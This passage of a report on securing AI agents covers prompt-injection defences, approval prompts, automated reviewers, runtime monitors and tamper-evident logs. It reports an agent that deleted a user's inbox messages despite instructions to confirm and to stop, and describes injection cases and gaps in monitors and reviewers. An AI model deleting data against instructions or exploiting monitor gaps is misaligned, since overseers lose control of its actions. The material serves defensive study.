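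Li, Wang and colleagues (*PACE*, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo itself to compare it with their own system. The table shows the success rate of the most effective group of attacks and the benchmark's score for useful work, first without CaMeL and then with it.

| Model | Attack success rate | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% → 0.3% | 62.6% → 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% → 28.1% | 75.7% → 60.0% |
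| gpt-5.6-luna | 100.0% → 36.1% | 73.8% → 57.0% |

The rates of 28.1% and 36.1% are surprising for a design in which tool results never reach the planning model. Some attacks may have changed the arguments of a call already in the program, which policies on labels are meant to catch. The rerun's configuration may also have contributed. In the same experiments, FIDES, an information-flow system from Microsoft researchers, did worse than no defence on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents. When the model was Qwen, attacks succeeded in 40.5% of cases with FIDES and 19.0% without it. Kolluri and colleagues, who work on FIDES, reported no successful attacks on WASP for a system built on FIDES, but they used other models.

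The loss of useful work is more consistent across the tests. The loss with CaMeL was 16 to 27 percentage points in the rerun. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. This fits their explanation that more capable models write better programs in advance, although the pattern was not perfectly regular.

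### Data that loses its label

CaMeL protects a single agent, and a message to another agent can undo that protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, all using CaMeL and GPT-5.2. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but an entry in the database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

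The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the injected request, into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated those instructions as coming from its user and added the email to its program.

To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data. Their interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and data keeps its label when it passes to another agent. With this change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the models. The change reduced useful work on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average. Combined with a policy on who may read the data, the same method could stop the firm's newsletter agent from emailing the case agent's confidential summary to subscribers.

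Labels can also go missing within one program, as in this example:

```
urgent = "no"
if deadline_in_exhibit:
    urgent = "yes"
```

If the exhibit mentions no deadline, the last line never runs, and `urgent` keeps its original trusted label even though its value now depends on the exhibit. Garby and colleagues, whose analysis Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss, found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies. They also found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries a failed program, because the pattern of refusals may depend on confidential data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing Python with a more restricted language, because features such as exceptions make it hard to guarantee that the interpreter tracks every dependency.

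### Prompt Flow Integrity and its alerts

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system, PFI, that also divides the agent in two, but plans one step at a time and involves the user when untrusted data reaches a sensitive tool. The trusted agent sees a placeholder such as `#DATA0` instead of the untrusted text. It can pass the placeholder to a tool or ask the untrusted agent to extract something from the text. The untrusted agent has a restricted access token, so an injection that takes it over can't use the user's private files or email.

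If the trusted agent puts untrusted data into a privileged call or its final answer, PFI alerts the user and shows the text, its source and its destination. The trusted agent can also ask the user for approval to read the text as instructions. If the case agent emailed counsel a summary of Exhibit 14, PFI would alert the user even though counsel is allowed to read the exhibit, because its alerts depend on whether the data is trusted, not on who is permitted to read it.

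Kim and colleagues tested PFI on a modified AgentDojo that included attacks with false information as well as injected instructions. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded on 81.4% of tasks without a defence and on none with PFI. The agent completed 61.9% of tasks with PFI, compared with 81.4% without it. No attacks succeeded with PFI on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro either. However, they counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever PFI alerted the user, so these results hold only if users never approve a harmful request. PFI raised an average of 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked the user before every call.

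Of the 108 tasks that succeeded without PFI and failed with it, 76% failed because the trusted agent misused a placeholder or asked the untrusted agent for the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues expect better prompts or further training to reduce these errors. The extra model calls increased response time by 63% on AgentDojo and more than tripled it on a set of command-line tasks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of overhead as a practical obstacle for agents that must respond quickly.

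### PACE's two checks at each call

PACE lets the model read untrusted text and intervenes just before each tool call. It records which files, results and earlier calls supplied the call's arguments, then makes two checks. The path check looks for a route from untrusted or confidential data to a harmful effect, and usually blocks the call if it finds one. The effect check compares what the call would do against permissions derived from the user's request, much as ToolFence does.

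The path check detects copied text and some simple encodings, but not paraphrases or translations. If the case agent wrote "just under half a million", PACE might not trace the phrase to the settlement memo. CaMeL would still label the phrase, because the interpreter labels everything that the reading model writes after seeing the memo.

Li, Wang and colleagues prove that PACE blocks the routes it has recorded, but the proof applies to a stricter version than the one they tested. In the tested version, the effect check can restore a call that the path check has blocked. On AgentDojo, the tested version reduced attack success to 0.0% with Qwen, 5.1% with DeepSeek and 8.1% with gpt-5.6-luna. Its score for useful work stayed within three points of the undefended agent's. They also used a program to search for new attacks on 30 cases in which the attacker wanted something the user had not authorized.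 The program succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, but the sample is small enough that the true success rate with PACE could still be as high as 11%.

### Labels that spread until little is allowed

The main objection to tracking data is that labels only accumulate. Each new document can add a restriction, and without a rule for removing labels, an agent that works long enough may end up unable to send anything to anyone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, and other researchers call it label creep.

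PACE's component tests show how severe it can be. Li, Wang and colleagues switched the two checks on and off with Qwen as the agent, and the table gives the results for their AgentDojo cases.

| Checks in use | Attack success rate | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Effect check only | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Both | 0.0% | 65.2% |

On its own, the path check stopped every attack but also prevented most of the work. On AgentDyn, the successor to AgentDojo, it proposed intervening in 88% of recorded calls, and the agent completed no tasks when this was the only check. PACE remains useful because the effect check overrules many of these interventions. In these AgentDojo cases, the effect check alone also stopped every attack, so the test gives no evidence that tracking data improved security there.

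Arranging the agents differently helps somewhat. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that shared data, without using a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that ran under, or introduced, a sensitive label. With five agents and four sensitive calls in a 20-call task, routing messages through a central agent raised that share by about five percentage points over direct connections. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents lowered the share.

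Using more agents also slowed the spread, because each one had read less. But a fully connected group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 increases the number to monitor from 10 to 190. No arrangement stopped the spread completely. However, the simulation counts every call under a sensitive label as a loss, and a real policy would allow many of them, including the summary for counsel.

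Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need rules for removing labels safely. Under the rules in *SafeFlow* (2026), a restriction stays in place until the system has confirmed that the task needs the release and that the recipient is authorized. A model's explanation can't remove it. The law firm could write a rule that releases only an exhibit's number and arrival date from the case folder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much each source contributed to an output. That would allow more emails, but an estimate could be wrong, so the firm would lose the guarantee that a strict label gives.

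### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

An agent can't plan some tasks until it has read something. Suppose outside counsel replies asking for any documents that would answer a question in the attached letter. CaMeL's planning model has to write its program without seeing the letter, so it may not foresee which steps are needed to answer the question.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks CaMeL failed were of this kind. An ordinary agent could add a step after seeing a result, but CaMeL could follow only the branches it had planned. In some cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

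FIDES is more flexible because its planning model can open a variable and read the text, but the model's context then takes on the text's label, which restricts later calls. Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES into Prudentia, which gives the planning model information about the policies and requires it to justify opening a variable. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

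With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 35.5% for an agent with labels but no hidden variables. An agent without labels that had to ask before every consequential call completed 24.3%.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that this last agent is the right baseline. In earlier tests, information-flow systems lost up to 30% of completed tasks, but the comparison was with agents that could act without asking anyone. The argument is convincing for a firm that already requires approval for every email, since labels would reduce interruptions. A firm whose agents currently send email freely would still lose useful work.

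### The work of writing labels and policies

Someone has to decide which sources to trust, who may read each document and which tools are sensitive. The law firm could take the lists of readers from its document system's permissions, but those permissions may not distinguish an opponent's exhibit from the firm's own memo. A wrong label can cause a leak or block a legitimate email, even if the tracking works correctly.

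Extending a system to a new kind of work takes further effort. In SafeFlow, the operator must define each new label, the evidence for applying it, the tools it concerns, how far it spreads and when the system may release the data. For CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to each tool's description, because the planning model writes code to process results it hasn't seen. They consider this a modest job that an operator does once for each set of tools.

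PFI treats all tool results as untrusted by default, which is safe but causes many alerts. Kim and colleagues propose that tool developers supply trust labels and that a central registry review them, as app stores do for phone apps. Users could also choose to trust a source permanently after an alert. That saves effort later but is risky for a source such as a shared folder, which may contain both a trusted colleague's documents and an attacker's.

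### False content that breaks no rule

An exhibit can do harm even if it contains no instructions. If it gives the wrong date for a contract, the case agent may repeat that date in its summary for counsel. Counsel is permitted to read both the exhibit and the summary, so a rule that checks only who may read the data allows the agent to email the summary. The label records that the summary depends on an untrusted document, but not whether the date is correct.

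Rules like ToolFence's, which accept sensitive arguments only from approved sources, are less useful for summaries, because a summary is supposed to report what the documents contain.

PFI alerts the user when untrusted text reaches an email or the final answer. Kim and colleagues report no false positives for these alerts, which follows from their definition of any use of untrusted data in a privileged call as unsafe. The lawyer would get an alert for every summary of an exhibit, even when the exhibit was accurate, and would still have to check the contract to find the wrong date.

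A model that resists injected instructions may still accept false content. In Kim and colleagues' tests without a defence, injected instructions succeeded on 12.4% of AgentDojo tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but attacks using false or malicious data succeeded on 38.1%. The case agent could use its labels to mark statements in the summary that come only from the opposing party, so that counsel knows which ones to verify.

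## Human approval and live monitoring

Suppose the lawyer asks the case agent to send counsel "the latest version" of a contract. An allowlist can restrict the recipient and labels can restrict who reads the file, but neither determines which version the lawyer meant. Many operators therefore require a person to approve such a call before it runs. Others let the call run and monitor the agent's behaviour, so that someone can stop it partway through a task.

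### Which calls go to a person

The harness or the broker has to enforce the pause for approval, because either can hold back a call whatever the model does. Telling the agent to ask first isn't enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

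*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks. The software first refuses any call that matches a deny rule, then runs any call that matches an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person. Whoever writes the rules considers whether anyone could undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do. The case agent can read an exhibit without approval because reading changes nothing. The lawyer must approve an email to counsel because no one can recall it once it is sent. The software refuses any email to an unlisted address because sending one is never part of the job.

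Requiring a person to approve too many tool calls removes much of the benefit of using an agent. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, says in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that requiring approval for every action on live systems made agents "nearly useless" during incidents. He lets read-only queries run within an approved scope and requires human approval for changes that are irreversible or could affect a lot at once.

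If the law firm's agents make 400 calls a day and a person takes 20 seconds to decide on each, approving them all takes about two hours and 13 minutes a day. If a rule sends only 5% of the calls to the person, the 20 decisions take less than seven minutes.

The shorter time is worth having only if the rule selects the right calls. If the rule selects a share *s* of the harmful calls and the person refuses a share *h* of those, the two together stop

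*s* × *h*

of the harmful calls. Suppose four of the 400 calls are harmful and the rule selects three of them. Even a perfect reviewer can't stop the fourth, which runs without anyone seeing it. A reviewer who refuses two of the three stops half of the harm.

### What the person sees

A reviewer who sees only a command may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

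In other cases, the harm comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. When the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor, the tool, the recipient and the file name all look right.

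Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
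| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of reorganising it is uncertain. Between the last two rows, harmful approvals fell by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either prompt.

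The fourth prompt quotes the user's restriction word for word and takes the tool, file and recipient from a record that the agent can't alter. It then states the combined effect in a sentence and links to the events behind it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, also suggests showing whether an action is recoverable. A prompt for the case agent could combine these ideas:

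```
You asked for    "Send counsel a summary. Leave out the partner's notes."
Action           send_email, once
Recipient        counsel@marlowe.example
Attachment       summary.pdf
Effect           Sends counsel a file built from exhibit-14.pdf
                 and partner-notes.docx
Can be undone    No
```

The lawyer can see at once that the summary may contain the notes. If the agent changes the attachment after the lawyer approves it, the approval must no longer count. Tying the approval to the file's hash ensures this.

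Detailed prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, the firm's 20 daily decisions would take 11 minutes, and approving all 400 calls would take about three hours and 40 minutes. Detailed prompts are therefore mainly practical for operators who send few calls to a person for approval.

### Approving a batch

If the lawyer wants to send counsel 12 exhibits in 12 emails, approving each call means answering 12 nearly identical prompts. A bounded batch needs only one approval, which lists the 12 files and the recipient, limits the agent to one email per file, and expires after an hour. The broker checks each email against the list, so a thirteenth file or a second recipient needs a new approval.

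The lawyer can see everything the batch permits before approving it, and an exhibit from the wrong case may stand out more in a list than in a prompt of its own. But one careless click releases 12 files. A batch also doesn't suit work where each step depends on the last, because nobody can list the arguments in advance.

Clicking "don't ask again" permits calls that nobody has seen yet. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that the coding agents Codex and Copilot CLI distinguish a single approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. It also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure, so an agent's developer shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user trusts the agent.

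Lasting permissions are often very broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allow any Python command, which is close to allowing everything, since a Python script can delete or upload files.

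An operator could instead ask users to set rules for whole categories of action in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group reviewed each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

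The group with rules blocked the least overreach, at 39.6%, compared with 59.6% for the group that had to approve each action and 53.9% for the group with the model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

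Participants may have welcomed some of the actions Yan counted as overreach. In the group that had to approve every action, 88% agreed to an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the group with rules, so assignment to groups wasn't fully random.

Applying such rules to real tools introduces further errors. Yan built a proxy that uses a language model to assign each tool to categories based on its description. When Yan simulated a "never" rule, the proxy let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

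### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. A careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they look at plans more closely. However, a user may also reject a safe plan because it is a poor way to do the job.

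In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers did much worse than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who refused 45% of harmful requests even with the plainest prompt. This may be partly because half of the volunteers' requests were harmful, whereas the testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to normal work. But the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval in its own product.

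If fatigue is this strong, a reviewer who sees fewer calls may stop more harm. A reviewer who sees all 400 calls and refuses 5% of the harmful ones stops 5% of the harm. If a rule instead selects 20 calls that include three-quarters of the harmful ones, and the reviewer refuses 17% of the harmful calls selected, that stops about 13% of the harm. Both results are poor, so a firm shouldn't rely on approval for anything that a fixed rule could prevent.

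Running more of the work inside a sandbox, where the agent can do little damage, can reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. If each of the firm's 400 calls had needed a prompt, the same reduction would leave 64, or about 21 minutes of decisions. In its *Auto-review* documentation, OpenAI advises operators who see too many routine requests to start by adjusting the sandbox's boundary rather than teaching a reviewer to approve them. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks those it doesn't want the agent to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

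Too many prompts also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, so even a well-designed prompt gives no protection in those sessions.

### Automated approval

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer modes in which a model, instead of a person, decides whether to approve an agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

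Auto mode first lets through edits to files inside the project and tools that can't change anything, such as text search. A fast classifier checks most other actions and gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, a second stage examines the same information more carefully and makes the final decision.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. If the case agent used it, a hidden instruction in Exhibit 14 wouldn't reach the classifier, and the agent's explanations couldn't influence whether an email was approved. But the classifier couldn't check whether the agent copied an address from the engagement letter or made it up.

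When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

Anthropic published error rates for each stage:

| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls by its employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's wishes that got through, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
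| Synthetic attempts to leak data that got through, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a lawyer's instruction to "tidy up the case folder" as consent to delete old drafts. Anthropic says auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems.

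The classifier still did far better than the 1,053 testers. It blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands, including all but six of those the testers had refused. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised the total only to 89.6%, so a tired reviewer adds almost nothing.

Harder tests give worse results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. The rate is weak evidence about ordinary work, but it shows that the list of actions exempt from review matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. If the firm exempted everything inside the case folder, the classifier would never check a call that overwrote the settlement memo.

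The classifier's contribution to stopping prompt injection is hard to measure on the newest models. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was only 0.09%.

OpenAI's version is described in <br>

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. The agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects, and then approves or refuses each request. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes.

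Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers only three kinds of attack and falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses too minor to matter. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, but this is a weak test of its judgement because tired users approve nearly everything.

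Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that it does not guarantee security. A model that hid its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

### Three ways to monitor a running agent

A monitor follows the whole run, so it can detect a pattern that no single call reveals. The table compares three methods.

| Method | Input | What causes an alert | Who can stop the agent | Published error rates |
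|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Calls, arguments and the history of each file | A call or series of calls matches a rule | The broker, immediately | Hossain and colleagues: 10.8% missed, 4.2% false alarms |
| Comparison with usual behaviour | Counts over time, such as files read or computing power used | Activity far outside the agent's normal range | Usually a security team, after investigating | No general rate |
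| A model that reads sequences | The user's messages and the agent's calls | The model judges that the actions are harmful or unauthorized | Software before the call, or a team afterwards | Anthropic: 17% missed, 0.4% false alarms |

A fixed rule might stop the case agent after three refused calls in a minute. Hossain and colleagues built a more elaborate monitor that records which files the agent used to make each new file and compares the result with the user's restrictions. It detected 107 of 120 harmful calls, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. It raised five false alarms on 120 harmless calls.

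When Hossain and colleagues let this monitor block calls by an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B, attacked runs that ended in an unauthorized action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The monitor relies on a complete history. It detected 69 of the 80 harmful calls that depended on earlier steps when it had the history, but only 16 without it.

A monitor that compares an agent's activity with its usual behaviour doesn't need a separate rule for each kind of harm. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Andrew Tannenbaum, a cybersecurity lawyer at A&O Shearman, gives unexpectedly heavy computer use as an example of something to investigate. If the case agent normally reads 30 files and sends one email, reading 3,000 files overnight would trigger an alert, even if the reason was a legitimate new case with 3,000 exhibits. The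 monitor might never flag an agent that leaked one file a day.

The article also describes what Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calls a "guardian agent", which combines fixed checks with AI to watch other agents. Neither Tannenbaum nor Hollis gives error rates, and a rate measured at one firm might not apply to another whose agents do more varied work.

A model can also check whether a sequence of actions makes sense as a whole. OpenAI uses one to monitor its internal coding agents. Over five months, it monitored tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. It raised none at the highest severity. OpenAI's safety and incident-response teams review the alerts, but the monitor checks actions only after they happen, so an agent may have finished before anyone responds.

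OpenAI says that this monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because both the employees and the monitor may have missed some incidents.

A correct alert also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, as when OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June. The response can be less drastic than ending the run. For example, if the case agent reads an unusually large number of files, the harness could pause it until the lawyer has reviewed its activity.

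### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Let *r* be the share of calls that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful calls that the monitor misses, and *f* the share of harmless calls that cause an alert. The share of alerts that are real is then

*r*(1 − *m*) / (*r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*)

The next table applies Anthropic's rates for both stages of its classifier, *m* = 17% and *f* = 0.4%, to 10,000 calls, the number the law firm's agents would make in 25 working days.

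| Harmful calls in 10,000 | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 40 | 2% |

Nearly all the calls are harmless in every row, so the number of false alerts hardly changes. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 250 to about one in 12,000 before half the alerts were real. The fast stage alone would raise about 850 false alerts to find that one harmful call, so people could not use it as an alarm.

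A test with many harmful calls can overstate the share of a monitor's alerts that would be real in ordinary use. In Hossain and colleagues' test, half of the calls were harmful, and 95.5% of the monitor's alerts were real. If only one call in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 2% of its alerts would be real.

Whether this matters depends on how much work the alerts create. The law firm would get fewer than two alerts a day, which someone could easily check. An operator with 1,000 times as many calls, one in 10,000 of them harmful, would get about 1,630 alerts a day. Checking them at 20 seconds each would take about nine hours and find 33 harmful calls. The reviewers would also be looking at a long series of mostly harmless requests, the situation in which Anthropic's testers did worst.

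If software handles the first response, a false alarm is much less disruptive. In auto mode, the agent usually has to retry once, and the system alerts a person only after repeated blocks. The limit of three blocks in a row keeps many isolated errors from reaching a person, but an agent that retries a harmless action in nearly the same way may trigger the same false alarm each time.

### Detection delays and bypassed approval

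Many organisations find out late that an agent has exceeded its task. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* describes a 2026 survey by the security company Delinea, in which fewer than one in five organisations detected the most recent case of an agent accessing data outside its intended scope as it happened. Respondents often reported taking a day or longer to detect it. Nearly all the IT and security leaders surveyed (99.7%) had a formal policy on what data AI tools could access, but only about 51% of organisations checked access against it in real time.

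The survey also found that 76% of employees had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. The approval in question is permission to use a tool at all, not approval of individual calls. If a lawyer uses their own account to connect an unapproved agent to the firm's documents, the agent's calls don't go through the firm's broker, so they won't be monitored there.

Delinea sells software that authorizes AI agents' actions and makes their sessions visible, so it benefits if companies believe they lack that control and visibility. Help Net Security's article doesn't give the number of respondents, and some answers depend on people's memory of an incident. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the problems are common than of their exact frequency.

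The SANS Institute's *2026 ITDR Report* (2026) found that organisations often need more time to contain identity attacks after detecting them. It reports that 68% detect such attacks within 24 hours, but only 55% contain them in that time. The survey covers identity attacks in general, most of which need not involve AI agents.

Containing an agent can require both revoking its credentials and ending its session. Help Net Security reports that some organisations can do the first immediately but need more time to do the second. After the broker cuts off the case agent's email, the agent's process can still read and change files inside the sandbox until someone shuts it down.

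## Logs that reveal tampering

After someone stops an agent, the firm needs the log to find out what the agent did, and a client who wants to check the firm's answer needs it too. An administrator can usually edit an ordinary log without leaving a trace, so the client needs a log that reveals later changes. Such a log can still contain false entries, because the methods that reveal changes don't check whether an entry was true to begin with.

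### What an entry must contain

A log line that reads "case-agent sent an email" can't settle a dispute about which documents the email included or whether anyone approved it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder whose entries have eight parts. Six are used to reconstruct the action: the call the model proposed, the policy version and its decision, any human approval, the call as executed, its effect, and the sources of the inputs. The other two identify the code that was running and any other agent that delegated the task.

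Suppose the case agent emails five documents to outside counsel. With the six parts that describe the action, the entry could look like this:

```
Entry           2
Time            10:02:15
Agent and user  case-agent, for the lawyer who made the request
Proposed call   send_email to counsel@marlowe.example, five attachments
Policy          version 12, allowed
Approval        grant 8841, approved by the lawyer at 10:02:11
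Executed call   send_email to counsel@marlowe.example, attachments
                7c1e...b2, 40aa...19, e03d...77, 95f2...0c, 1b68...d4
Effect          mail service accepted message 5f20
Inputs          lawyer's request; exhibit-14.pdf, hash 90ab...3e
```

The entry records the proposed and executed calls separately because faulty software could change the attachments between the two. It includes the policy version because the firm may have changed its rules since. The hash of Exhibit 14 lets an investigator confirm which version of the file the agent read, and then search that version for hidden instructions. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models and some providers may forbid customers to log it.

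*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from the log, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, if a firm requires approval for every email but its log has no approval field, an auditor can't use the log to check compliance, however many calls it contains. The log also needs to record refused calls and retries. If it shows only an approved email, an auditor can't tell whether that was the agent's first attempt or a reworded version of an email that was refused.

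A log entry written after an agent sends an email is poor evidence that a policy check came first. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) therefore proposes two entries for such actions in high-risk systems, one recording the decision before the call and one recording the result afterwards. But the recorder itself fills in the field that gives each entry's timing, so a dishonest operator could write both entries after the event. To rule this out, the operator would need an outside party to timestamp the first entry before the email is sent.

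Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated runs and looked for the policy check on a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct one. The researchers chose the questions themselves and compared their format with plain logging rather than a mature audit product, so the difference may not be as large in a real investigation.

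### A hash chain over four entries

A hash chain links the entries so that changing one affects the fingerprints of all those after it. Let *rᵢ* be the contents of entry *i*, and let *H* be a hash function such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 32 bytes long. The recorder computes

*hᵢ* = *H*(*rᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ*₋₁)

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each fingerprint thus depends on the current entry and, through the previous fingerprint, on every earlier one.

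If two programs saved the same log entry with its fields in a different order, they would get different fingerprints, and an auditor might mistake the difference for tampering. Bindschaedler et al. and Sharif both avoid this by allowing only one byte sequence for each entry.

Suppose the firm wants to hide three of the five attachments, so it changes "five" to "two" in entry 2 and deletes three of the hashes. The table shows the result, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

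| Entry | What it records | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `exhibit-14.pdf` | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | Emailed counsel, five attachments changed to two | 81d4 | c620 |
| 3 | Tried to email `archive@rival.example`, refused | 5b07 | e19a |
| 4 | Ended the task | a2ce | 0d73 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at entry 2. If the firm replaces 81d4 with c620, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 fails because the recorder had computed 5b07 from 81d4. If the firm corrects entry 3 as well, entry 4 fails.

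### What the chain misses

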